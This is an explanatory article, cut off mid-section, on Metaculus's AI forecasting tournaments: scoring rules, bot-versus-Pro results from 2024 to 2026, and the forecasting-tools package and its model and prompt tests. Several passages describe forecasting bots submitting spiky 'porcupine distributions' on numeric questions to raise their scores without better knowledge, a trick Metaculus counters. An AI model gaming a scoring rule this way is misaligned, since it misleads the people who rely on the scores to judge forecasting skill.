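# Metaculus's AI forecasting tournaments: results against Pro Forecasters, the forecasting-tools package and lessons from bot builders

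## How the tournaments work and how forecasts are scored

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform whose users assign probabilities to future events. Since July 2024 it has also run tournaments that only programs may enter. Each program, or bot, researches a question, uses a large language model to arrive at a forecast and submits it without human help. Metaculus also gives some of the same questions to ten paid Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom it picks for their excellent records on the site and their history of explaining their reasoning clearly. The main result of a season is the gap between the combined forecasts of the best bots and of the Pros. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap in the latest season was too small to distinguish from chance.

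All the questions are live, meaning that nobody knows the answer when the forecasts are submitted. In backtesting, where a bot forecasts events that are already over, the answer can leak through the model's training data or through a search that returns an article written after the event. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) gives this risk as a main reason for the design. Another reason it gives is that the questions are new every season, so there is no fixed test to train a bot on.

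Bots can copy other people's forecasts even when the questions are live. The rules of the first contest, which Metaculus published in 2024, allowed a bot to use anything a human forecaster could find, including public forecasts on other platforms. Metaculus therefore hid the forecasts most worth copying. Bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, and while a question was open they could not see the Community Prediction, which is the combined forecast of Metaculus users.

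### From daily yes/no questions to four-month seasons

In 2024 Metaculus announced four quarterly contests with $30,000 in prizes each. The first opened on 8 July. Metaculus posted five to ten yes/no questions every day. Each stayed open for 24 hours, and only the forecast standing at the close counted. Questions about quantities were split into yes/no questions about thresholds, so a question about US GDP growth became one about whether it would exceed 2% and another about whether it would exceed 4%. Metaculus used this format because it wanted to test reasoning and because submitting a whole probability distribution through its API was still awkward.

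Many of the rules were meant to keep people from intervening in the bots' forecasts. Builders could improve a bot during the season and test it on closed questions, but they could not look at its forecast on an open question and then adjust the bot. A forecast counted only if the bot posted a written rationale with it. Competitors could read the rationale once the question had closed.

Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. It also changed the timing so that ten questions opened together at a random hour each weekday and closed at the end of that hour. In its *AI Forecasting Benchmark* post on the new format, Metaculus described the random timing as a way to reinforce the ban on human help.

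After the fourth quarterly contest, the series moved to three seasons a year, each lasting about four months with 300 to 500 questions and a $50,000 prize pool, according to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*. MiniBench runs alongside the main season as a series of two-week contests, each with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Software writes and resolves the MiniBench questions from public data such as stock prices, Google Trends and US economic statistics. Metaculus expects this automation to make the results noisier, but builders learn within weeks whether a change to a bot helped, and newcomers can use a round to practice for the main season.

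Metaculus introduced the name FutureEval on 12 February 2026 for its bot tournaments, the human comparison and a separate leaderboard on which it runs major models with one fixed prompt. Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026) puts the prize money at $175,000 a year.

### One question in the Spring 2026 season

The Spring 2026 season, which Wilson (2026) analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, ran from January to April. It had 173 bots and 327 questions, of which Metaculus annulled 30. The questions came in three types:

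- Binary (56% of the questions): "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" The answer was Yes.
- Numeric (31%): the average US price of a gallon of regular gasoline in April 2026. It came to $4.103.
- Multiple choice (13%): where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, with four options. The answer was second or third.

A numeric forecast is a probability distribution over a range of values, a format that some bot builders could exploit. If the answer must be a whole number, such as a monthly count of Airbus deliveries, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers and none in between. This raises its score without any better knowledge of the subject. Metaculus calls the resulting row of spikes a "porcupine distribution", and a human drawing a curve on a screen cannot easily match it. When Metaculus finds such a question, it converts it to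 a discrete type, which scores whole outcomes.

About a third of the bots' questions also went to the Pros. Metaculus drew these at random from each week's upcoming bot questions, with some limits to space out the schedule. A year earlier, its staff had picked them by hand. The Pros had three days to forecast each question in a private tournament closed to the bots. They could see one another's forecasts and argue in the comments, so their ten forecasts were not independent. The bots got the question only for the last hour and a half of those three days. New questions opened every two hours around the clock, so each bot had to notice a question, research it and submit a forecast within that window at any time of day or night. The question then closed for both groups, and only the forecasts standing at that moment counted.

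Both sides therefore finish with access to the same day's news, though the Pros have had far longer to think and have not worked alone. How fair this makes the comparison is debatable, but the timing means that a bot can't beat the Pros merely because it forecast later.

### Choosing and combining the teams

Metaculus has always chosen the bot team using a separate set of questions that only bots answered. With dozens of bots competing, some will do well by luck, and choosing the team by results against the Pros would partly reward luck on those questions. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* compares this selection method to a qualification tournament, since the Pros also earned their places on earlier questions.

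Metaculus has changed how it chooses the bot team. For the third quarter of 2024, Liptay (2024), in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, ranked the bots by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around their average score, which favours bots that were both good and consistent. He then tested teams of different sizes on the bot-only questions and chose the best-scoring size, nine. In the next quarter, Metaculus reported that the best team was a single bot, Phil Godzin's pgodzinai. Since the first quarter of 2025, the team has been the ten bots with the highest total score on the bot-only questions, a rule Metaculus chose before it knew that quarter's results.

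The qualifying set can change which bots make the team. In Spring 2026, cassi finished sixth on the full leaderboard but missed the team, while laertes made the team despite finishing outside the overall top ten.

Metaculus combines the ten bots' forecasts differently for each type of question. For a binary question, it takes the median, so one extreme forecast has little effect. For multiple choice, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the medians for four options were 10, 50, 30 and 5%, which sum to 95%, the second option would rise from 50% to about 52.6%. For numeric questions, it averages the bots' probability distributions. If half the bots expected gasoline at about $3.90 and the other half at about $4.20, the combined distribution would have a peak near each price, but none at $4.05. Metaculus uses the same rules to combine the Pro team's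 forecasts. If a bot misses a question, Metaculus leaves it out of the team for that question.

### The two scores

Both scores start from the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a bot put 70% on Yes, that probability is 0.70 if the answer is Yes and 0.30 if it is No. Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of this probability. The logarithm makes the rule "proper", meaning forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

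The *peer score* compares one forecaster with everyone else on the same question. In Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* the formula comes down to:

peer score = 100 × ln(p / G)

Here p is the forecaster's probability for the outcome and G is the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities (multiply the n probabilities together and take the nth root). For numeric questions, the height of the predicted curve at the true value replaces the probability. The tournaments use the *spot* peer score, which applies this formula once, when the question closes, whereas ordinary peer scores average over the whole time a question is open.

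Suppose three bots give probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that then happens. For the first bot, G is the geometric mean of the other two forecasts, the square root of 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.548. Its score is 100 × ln(0.8 / 0.548), about +37.9. The other two bots score −5.3 and −32.6. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a score of zero is average among the bots on that question. The ten highest-ranked bots of Spring 2026 averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points a question.

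The *head-to-head score* is the same calculation with only two competitors, the bot team and the Pro team:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability of the outcome / Pro team's probability of the outcome)

A negative score means that the bots did worse than the Pros. Suppose the bot team forecasts 60% and the Pros forecast 80%. If the answer is Yes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.80), or −28.8. If the answer is No, the probabilities given to that outcome are 40% and 20%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.20), or +69.3. If the true chance is 80%, exactly as the Pros forecast, the bots still win one time in five, and their average score is 0.8 × (−28.8) + 0.2 × 69.3, or about −9. A single question is therefore very weak evidence of who forecasts better, and even a hundred questions leave considerable noise.

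To give a sense of scale, Liptay imagines a series of questions that are all true coin flips. If one forecaster always predicts 50% and another randomly predicts 28% or 72%, the second would average about −11.3 against the first, which is also what the bot team scored against the Pros in the first contest.

### What a confident error costs

Because the score is logarithmic, a forecaster loses much more by being confident in the wrong answer than they gain by being confident in the right one. In the table, the Pros' forecast stays at 80% and only the bot team's forecast changes.

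| Bot team's forecast | Score if Yes | Score if No | Average if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −28.8 | +69.3 | −9.2 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | +17.2 | −138.6 | −14.0 |
| 99% | +21.3 | −299.6 | −42.9 |

If the bots forecast 99% and the Pros forecast 80%, the bots gain about 21 points when the event happens and lose about 300 when it doesn't. They need just over fourteen successes to offset one failure, so the 99% forecast outscores the Pros' on average only if such events happen more than about 93% of the time. Raising the bots' forecast from 95% to 99% adds about four points to the gain and more than doubles the loss.

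In the first contest, mf-bot-3, which Metaculus ran itself on Anthropic's Claude, gave a 1% chance to a music-award result that the median bot put at 62%. The event happened, and mf-bot-3 lost 383 peer points on that question. At the Spring 2026 winner's average of 18.9 points a question, a bot would need about twenty questions to make up the loss. The Pros had not forecast the question, so the loss did not affect mf-bot-3's head-to-head record against them. Metaculus pointed out that in late September 2024 the same bot ranked 40th on the bot leaderboard but first among individual bots against the Pros. It attributed such differences mostly to noise.

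Metaculus accepts binary forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits these losses. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the worst possible peer score on a binary question as −691, which a bot gets if it forecasts one limit, everyone else forecasts the other, and everyone else is right.

### Why a missed question hurts

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their spot peer scores. A missed question adds zero, the same as an average forecast, so a good bot that skips a question misses out on points it could have expected to gain. In Spring 2026 Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.26 points a question, slightly more than the runner-up, Preseen-Atlas, but finished fifth because it forecast on fewer questions. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 228 questions for Preseen-Chestnut and 290 for Preseen-Atlas. A bot called futuresearch had an average good enough for the top five but came 41st because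 it answered only 51 questions. Its average may have been due to luck, since 51 questions are too few to tell luck from skill. A weak bot loses nothing by skipping questions, and a builder who joins late starts at zero, in the middle of the table.

Some questions count for less in the total score because their answers are related. If a contest asks whether a figure will pass 1, 2 and 3, for example, a bot that gets one question right will probably get all three right. In 2024 Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1). Three such questions would weigh 0.5 each, or 1.5 together, and a group of 64 would count as roughly six. Later seasons kept weights for some bot-only questions, but every question shared with the Pro Forecasters has counted in full since the start of 2025.

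A bot's prize is proportional to the square of its total score, and a bot with a negative total wins nothing. A bot with twice another's points therefore wins four times as much money, which gives the builder of a good bot another reason to keep it running at all hours.

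## Bots against Pro Forecasters, 2024 to 2026

Metaculus has published six comparisons between a bot team and the Pros, and the Pros finished ahead in all six. Their lead was large in the first half of 2025, but in both 2026 seasons it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

| Season | Bots entered | Shared questions | Bot team size | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | p-value |
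|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | 113 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 (two-sided) |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | 96 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 (two-sided) |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | 96 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0007 (one-sided) |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | 93 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | 99 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | — | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 (two-sided) |

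The question counts for 2024 are weighted totals, because Metaculus discounted related questions that year. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides were equally good. A one-sided test counts only gaps in the Pros' favour, which halves the p-value, so the Spring 2026 value would be about 0.49 on a two-sided test. The Summer interval is an estimate based on the score and p-value Wilson reports.

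A score of −20.03 means that the bot team gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, as a geometric average over the questions. That is like forecasting 41% where the Pros forecast 50%. A score of −1.25 is like forecasting 49.4% against the same 50%.

### Four seasons without a clear trend

In the first contest, the Pros were better than the bots at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Metaculus found that the Pros' forecasts averaged 36 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on questions that resolved No, compared with 21 points for the bot team. The bots also overestimated how likely events were. Events they gave a 29% chance occurred 12% of the time.

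The bots' forecasts also often contradicted one another. For example, the chance that the total value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion must equal the chance that it would be between $1.5 and $2 trillion plus the chance that it would exceed $2 trillion. On sets of questions like this, the bot team's forecasts for the two parts added up to 24% more than its forecast for the whole, compared with 2% more for the Pros.

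In the next quarter the score rose from −11.3 to −8.9, and in February 2025 Metaculus announced that bots were "closing the gap". The change was far too small to support that claim, and staff later conceded to readers that the announcement's title was a bit dramatic. About half of the improvement came from one question, which asked whether Nvidia would have the largest market value in the world at the end of 2024. The bot team's only member, pgodzinai, assumed that Nvidia was worth $1.2 trillion when the true figure was $3.6 trillion. It forecast 3%, and the Pros forecast 72%. The answer was No, so the bot's mistake gained it 124 points and raised the season's average by roughly 1.3 points.

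By June 2025 the headline was that Pros "crush" bots. Metaculus had measured a gap of −17.7 for the first quarter, and the gap was even wider in the second. But the scores don't establish that bots had improved earlier or that they then got worse. As Metaculus pointed out, the true score could have been −15 throughout, since that value lies inside all four intervals. The average of the four scores, weighted by precision, is −14.9, and the scores vary around it about as much as they would by chance alone.

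Metaculus offered two explanations for the lower scores in 2025, though the decline may not have been real. The first was that the tournament had added numeric and multiple-choice questions. In the first quarter, the bots scored −9.8 on binary questions, much as they had in 2024, but −37.5 on multiple-choice questions. The second was that the Pros had improved with practice. The bots were probably improving too, since an in-house bot that stayed on GPT-4o fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96 over the year, although new entrants and small changes to that bot make its ranking only a rough guide.

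### The gap narrows in 2026

Metaculus lists no Pro comparison for Fall 2025, so it isn't known when in the second half of 2025 the bots began to catch up. By Spring 2026 the score had risen by almost 19 points, to −1.25. That rise is about four times the standard error of the difference, so unlike the earlier changes, it is much too large to be explained by noise.

The bots improved on every type of question. The table gives Metaculus's head-to-head scores for the first and second quarters of 2025 and for Spring 2026, with the number of questions in brackets.

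| Season | Binary | Multiple choice | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −37.5 (24) | −8.7 (20) |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −32.9 (17) | −23.2 (21) |
| Spring 2026 | −2.51 (63) | −5.02 (9) | +3.47 (21) |

Nine multiple-choice questions are too few to say much about that format. Spring had fewer multiple-choice questions, the type that had hurt the bots most, but this change accounts for little more than one point of the bot team's improvement. If the team had kept its scores on each question type from the second quarter of 2025, it would have averaged about −18.7 on the Spring mix.

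The two teams' forecasts also moved closer together, and large disagreements in either direction became much rarer. The standard deviation of the score across questions fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in Spring.

The Pros had the better score on 64% of the Spring questions, but the total was nearly even because many of the bot team's wins were by larger margins than its losses.

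In Summer the score was −0.26. Wilson found no significant change since Spring (p = 0.784). The Summer estimate is closer to zero, but its standard error is larger (about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in Spring), so it is weaker evidence that the true gap is small.

### Why "not significant" does not mean equal

Metaculus warned that the Spring result "should not be confused with a tie", because a test that fails to find a difference may have had too little data to find it. The 95% interval is more informative than the p-value here, since it ranges from the Pros being almost five points better to the bots being more than two points better.

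The interval can also be used to estimate how many questions would settle the matter. It extends 3.62 points either side of the average, which for 99 questions is about 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is 1.82 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for a single question.

Suppose the Pros' true advantage is 1.25 points, exactly what Metaculus measured. For a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of questions must be

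n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,300

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detection. At about 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting the required questions would take more than four years, and the bots would have changed by then. With its 99 questions, Metaculus could expect to detect only a true gap of about 4.5 points or more. Detecting a true gap of 0.26 points would require about 30,000 questions at the spread seen in Spring.

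If the true gap was the same in both 2026 seasons, pooling them gives an estimate of about −1.0, with an interval from roughly −4.1 to 2.1. That is enough to claim parity for someone who considers five points negligible, but not yet for someone who cares about a difference of two points.

### Individual Pros, individual bots and larger teams

The Pros' lead is clearer when they compete as individuals. In both 2025 comparisons, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In Spring 2026, Pros took nine of the top ten places, with GreeneiBot2 tenth and Preseen-Atlas eleventh, just ahead of the last Pro. In Summer, according to Wilson, Pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten.

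Missed questions lowered bots' rankings here too. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16 points on the Spring questions it shared with the Pros, better than six of the ten Pros, but finished fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99. However, the field grew from 173 bots in Spring to 274 in Summer, which made it more likely that a bot would place high by luck.

Another reason to be careful with the individual table is that the Pros worked together, so each Pro's forecast already reflects some of what the other nine had found. Bots don't get this help from their rivals, and they gain more when Metaculus combines their forecasts. In Spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of four did best, but the differences between team sizes were mostly noise.

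Adding bots beyond the first ten lowered the Spring team's score until it levelled off at around 50 members. In Summer, the whole field of 274 bots scored −12.08 as a team, while the top ten scored −0.26. Combining forecasts helps when the forecasters are about equally good and their errors differ enough to cancel out. But each bot added after the first ten or so was weaker than the last, and a median over hundreds of bots mostly reflects the ordinary ones. The near-parity with Pro Forecasters in 2026 therefore applies only to a small group of top bots.

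### The forecast of parity in 2027

Metaculus' May 2026 synthesis, *AI Forecasting in 2026*, extends a straight line through the scores of successive frontier models and projects that they will pass the Pros around June 2027. At the time, the best model trailed the Pros by about 16 peer-score points. The projection looks too slow beside the team results. The Spring season had already closed, but Metaculus did not publish the season's near-even result until September.

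The projection covers bots that each run one model with one fixed prompt, while the bot team combines ten winners of a qualifying round, most of them with much more elaborate code. Metaculus estimated that the five best such bots in Fall 2025 beat a simple bot on the same model by 5 to 11 points a question. Combining ten good bots closes some of the remaining gap with the Pros. These gains can't simply be added, because peer scores from different fields are not strictly comparable, but they help explain how a single-prompt bot can be a year or more from matching the Pros while the best team is already close.

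Metaculus called the extrapolation naive, noting that progress could speed up or flatten out, that better scaffolding adds to the gains from better models, and that the Pros may also improve as their AI tools do.

### Is the comparison fair?

Several of the conditions favour the Pros. They have much longer than the bots for each question, with two days in 2025 and three in Spring 2026. The extra time matters less against a program that can read dozens of articles in minutes, but the bots' short window does rule out slow research. The Pros also benefit from discussion, whereas the members of a bot team never confer. When Metaculus asked some of the Pros what had improved their forecasting, they said that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped more than AI tools.

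Other conditions favour the bots, mainly on numeric questions. The platform rejects a numeric forecast that puts almost no probability inside the allowed range. Humans can't enter such a forecast either, but a bot that tries gets a missed question instead of a terrible score, and its team continues without it. Metaculus saw this mostly in bots with weaker models, so it probably did little for the top ten. "Porcupine" distributions, which have spikes on whole numbers, are more likely to have given bots unearned points. Metaculus may not have found every question they affected, and the bots came out ahead in Spring only on continuous numeric questions. Without any numeric questions, the bot team would have averaged about −2.8 instead of −1.25, which is further from even but still well within the noise.

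The choice of questions limits how far the result generalizes. Most can be answered within months from public news or data, such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries or the price of gasoline, and software that can search quickly and around the clock should do well on them. Governments and companies often want to know about events that are years away, or that have no data series and little news coverage. The tournaments include few such questions, and close scores between bots and Pro Forecasters on the rest are weak evidence of how the two would compare on these.

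The Pros may use AI in their research, so they are not a purely human benchmark. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo raised people's accuracy by 24 to 28%. How much the Pros gain from newer tools is unknown. The tournaments compare bots working alone with skilled people who can consult AI, so if the two tied, bots might already be ahead of people working without AI.

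### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

Two other contests support the same conclusion. In the Metaculus Cup, humans and bots compete as individuals on about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, reported that humans took the first two places in the Spring Cup and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. It described this as a statistical tie because luck plays a large part in such a short contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gave the standings on 20 August, while the Summer Cup was still running. Bots were first, fourth and fifth, and held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the standings are public.

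Simple bots ranked much lower. In the Spring Cup, a Metaculus bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. It also came 33rd among all 1,130 entrants, but most of them answered fewer questions.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The title of the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* states its July 2026 finding. The statistics resemble those from Metaculus. *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis, reports that the institute's test of whether the leading system, Cassi, was better than the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. It also found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had demonstrably beaten the market price they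 could see when they answered.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the dispute, has raised an objection about that price. Its *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market's, so a high score doesn't establish whether a system is forecasting or copying the market. The institute has since pointed to a top system's lead on "market questions" as a landmark. Good Judgment replied that some of these questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with just a climate database, whereas its clients ask about novel situations with sparse data.

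The copying charge applies less to the Metaculus tournaments, which hide the Community Prediction and the Pros' forecasts, although bots may still consult other platforms. The complaint about subject matter applies almost word for word, since one Spring 2026 question was where March would rank among the warmest on record. Even Alexander (2026), who holds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans, limits the claim to traditional questions. Alexander considers several abilities untested, including conditional forecasting, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

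## The forecasting-tools package, the template bot and controlled comparisons

Metaculus gives every entrant the code for a simple working bot. It also enters dozens of its own bots, called the Metac Bots, which run almost the same code with different language models and search services. The Metac Bots differ from one another in far fewer ways than rival bots on the main leaderboard do, so it is easier to tell why one scores higher than another.

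### What the package contains

The code comes from forecasting-tools, a Python package that Metaculus publishes under the MIT licence, so anyone can change it or use it in a commercial product. According to pepy.tech's *forecasting-tools* page, the author is Benjamin Wilson, who also writes Metaculus' season analyses. The page lists 0.3.7, released on 14 November 2026, as the latest version and shows about 1.46 million downloads. That count includes automated systems that reinstall the package whenever they run, so it is a poor measure of the number of users.

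The package is built around ForecastBot, a class (a reusable block of code) that handles the routine work of a forecasting bot. TemplateBot is a simple, ready-to-run version of it. Builders usually start from TemplateBot and replace only the parts they want to change. The package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists four such parts: one method for research and one each for forecasting yes/no, multiple-choice and numeric questions. For example, a builder can switch to a different search service by rewriting just the research method.

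The package also includes several research helpers. Smart Searcher combines the search engine Exa with a GPT model and links each claim to the paragraph it came from. Another tool collects evidence on a question and rates each item on about eight criteria. A third looks for base rates (how often similar events have happened), but by the documentation's estimate it gives decent results only about half the time.

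A separate component downloads a tournament's open questions from Metaculus and posts the bot's forecasts there, along with the written reasoning.

The last main component, the benchmarker, lets builders test a bot without waiting for events to happen. It picks open yes/no questions at random, each with at least 40 human forecasters, and treats the Community Prediction as if it were the true probability. Wilson gives the formula for the resulting "expected baseline score":

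expected baseline score = 100 × [c × (log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c) × (log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

Here c is the Community Prediction and p is the bot's forecast. If the community is at 70%, a bot that also forecasts 70% scores 11.9, a bot at 50% scores 0, and a bot at 90% scores −10.3. This score is much less noisy than one based on real outcomes, because luck in how events turn out doesn't affect it. But a bot loses points for disagreeing with the community even when the bot is right.

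### From a notebook to a repository

The first template, offered in *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2024), was a much simpler notebook that ran in a web browser. It fetched recent news from the search service Perplexity and sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Metaculus listed several other starting points for that first contest, including the code repository metac-bot-template, which is now the standard starting point and gets most of its functionality from forecasting-tools.

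In February 2025 Metaculus published a video showing how to set up the template in about 30 minutes. *Deploying a Forecasting Bot*, written by a superforecaster, reports that the unmodified template cost $0.109 a question to run, or about $33 for a season of 300 questions. Metaculus also offers entrants free model and search credits.

### One question through the template

Take the Spring 2026 question of whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. A Metac Bot handles it in six steps:

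1. It downloads the question with its background, the criteria that decide the answer and any fine print.
2. It searches for news, usually through AskNews, and receives a summary of many paragraphs.
3. It inserts all of this and the current date into a prompt of about 30 lines, which casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could turn out to be No and one way it could turn out to be Yes.
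4. It runs the prompt five times.
5. It extracts the probability from each reply, which should end with a line such as "Probability: 35%".
6. It combines the five probabilities into one forecast and submits it with the reasoning.

The prompt also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for these tournaments, where 67% of the yes/no questions in Spring 2026 resolved No, although the status quo is not always No.

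Running the prompt five times and taking the median reduces the effect of a single odd answer. The median of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 80%, for example, is 30%. But all five runs use the same news summary, so repetition would not help if the search missed an important article.

The extraction step can fail too. The example code on PyPI takes the last percentage in the reply, so if a model added "up from 20% last week" after its answer, the bot would submit 20%. Metaculus reports that its own bots missed some questions because of badly formatted replies and outages at model providers.

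### How a numeric answer becomes a curve

Numeric questions need more processing. The bot submits a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the answer will be at or below each value. The curve has 201 points, which divide the question's range into 200 equal bins.

The template asks the model for a few percentiles and fills in the curve between them. For example, a question about the price of gasoline might have a range of $3 to $5, divided into 200 one-cent bins. If the model gives a 10% chance of a price below $3.95 and a 50% chance of a price below $4.10, the 15 bins between those prices share 40% of the probability. A straight line between the two points gives each bin about 2.7%.

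In the announcement for the Spring 2026 season, Metaculus lowered the maximum probability a bot could put in one bin from 0.59 to 0.2. Even a bot that is certain of a price to the cent must now spread its forecast over at least five bins. The website already held human forecasters to the lower limit, so the change removed an advantage that bots had through the API. Builders who use forecasting-tools only had to update the package, which adjusts the curve just before submission.

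Unit mistakes are a particular danger on these questions. If the forecast should be in millions but the model gives it in single units, the whole distribution will probably fall outside the allowed range, in which case Metaculus rejects it and the bot misses the question. A smaller mistake can be worse, because the forecast may stay inside the range and count. According to Metaculus' May 2026 synthesis, the open-source bot nostreambot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units bug. Several prize winners from Fall 2025 also considered the template's numeric handling a weak point.

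### Comparing models

Metaculus ran 65 Metac Bots in Spring 2026 and left them unchanged all season, while other builders could switch models or rewrite prompts halfway through. It then scored the Metac Bots against one another, leaving out everyone else's forecasts. The seven highest-scoring bots all used AskNews.

| Model | Average peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
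| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, high reasoning | 8.94 | 6.35 to 11.53 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.62 | 5.12 to 12.11 |
| o3 | 8.46 | 5.18 to 11.74 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, reasoning | 7.22 | 3.84 to 10.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, high reasoning | 6.93 | 2.83 to 11.03 |
| GPT-4.1, optimised prompt | 6.84 | 3.10 to 10.57 |

The order near the top is uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.1 includes the average scores of the next four bots, and the best of 65 bots probably benefited from some luck. Newer or larger models did not always do better. OpenAI's older o3 finished within a fraction of a point of GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model than Sonnet, did not make the top twelve at either reasoning setting Metaculus tried. This may be because the shared prompt suits some models better than others, in which case the ranking partly measures how well each model works with it.

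The evidence on reasoning effort, meaning how much a model works through a problem before answering, is stronger. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, the chance of this result would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.004. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because all the models answered the same questions. If those questions happened to favour longer reasoning, the higher setting would have had an advantage in several of the comparisons at once.

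The test also doesn't measure the size of the gain, which varied a lot. The higher setting added 6.8 points for GPT-5.1 but only 2.7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 2.2 for GPT-5.2.

### Comparing search services

Eleven of the Spring bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with 3.47 points (95% interval −2.04 to 8.99), just ahead of AskNews with 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). Metaculus concluded that no service was clearly better than the others. It had found the same in three seasons of 2025, when the leading service kept changing.

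The services may still differ in quality. The interval for AskNews lay entirely above those of three setups, two using Exa and one using Google's search through Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so many comparisons, some such gaps could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume the services are interchangeable.

More surprisingly, the interval for AskNews overlapped with that of a bot that did no research. The intervals are wide enough that search could still have a large benefit. Metaculus' synthesis cites a live test of another system, AIA Forecaster, in which removing search made the average error 3.6 times as large.

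### Tuning the prompt

In June 2025 Wilson tested whether software could find a better prompt than the template's. The program started with the template prompt and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 25 alternatives. It tested each on 112 open yes/no questions and scored the forecasts against the Community Prediction. It then used Gemini to rewrite and combine the five best prompts into 25 more, and continued until it had tested 100. Wilson ran the winners on 230 other questions to check whether they had scored well on the first set only by luck.

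The table shows expected baseline scores on the second set, with 90% intervals. A forecaster who copied the Community Prediction exactly would have scored 38.8.

| Model | Template prompt | First optimised prompt | Second optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 ± 7.96 | 0.40 ± 7.09 | 11.72 ± 4.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 ± 6.28 | 21.53 ± 4.02 | 19.72 ± 4.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 ± 3.9 | 16.28 ± 6.63 | 18.11 ± 3.52 |

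GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, gained the most from the new prompts. With the template prompt, it did worse than it would have by answering 50% every time, but with the better of its new prompts it no longer did. GPT-4.1's improvement was smaller and less certain, and DeepSeek-R1 did not improve. The prompts found for GPT-4.1 also helped two other OpenAI models but lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so a prompt that helps one company's models may hurt another's.

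Metaculus then entered a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt in the Fall 2025 tournament, and the improvement disappeared. The bot averaged +2.76 points over about 350 questions, while GPT-4.1 with the ordinary prompt averaged +4.71. This result doesn't suggest that the new prompt helped, but it is only weak evidence that it did harm, because the intervals around a Metac Bot's average often extend three or four points on either side.

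Metaculus's second study of prompt optimisation, published in May 2026, lists several possible reasons. For example, the Community Prediction may have been out of date on some questions, or the training questions may have differed from the tournament's. Wilson had also run each prompt only once per question, whereas the tournament bots combine five runs. If the new prompt mainly prevented occasional wild answers, it would have helped less in a bot that already combined several forecasts.

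In Spring 2026 a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh among the 65 Metac Bots, ahead of several newer models. A fair test of the prompt would also need the score of an otherwise identical bot with the ordinary prompt.

### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

Builders can also leave the prompt alone and adjust the probabilities it produces. Platt scaling does this with a formula fitted to past questions:

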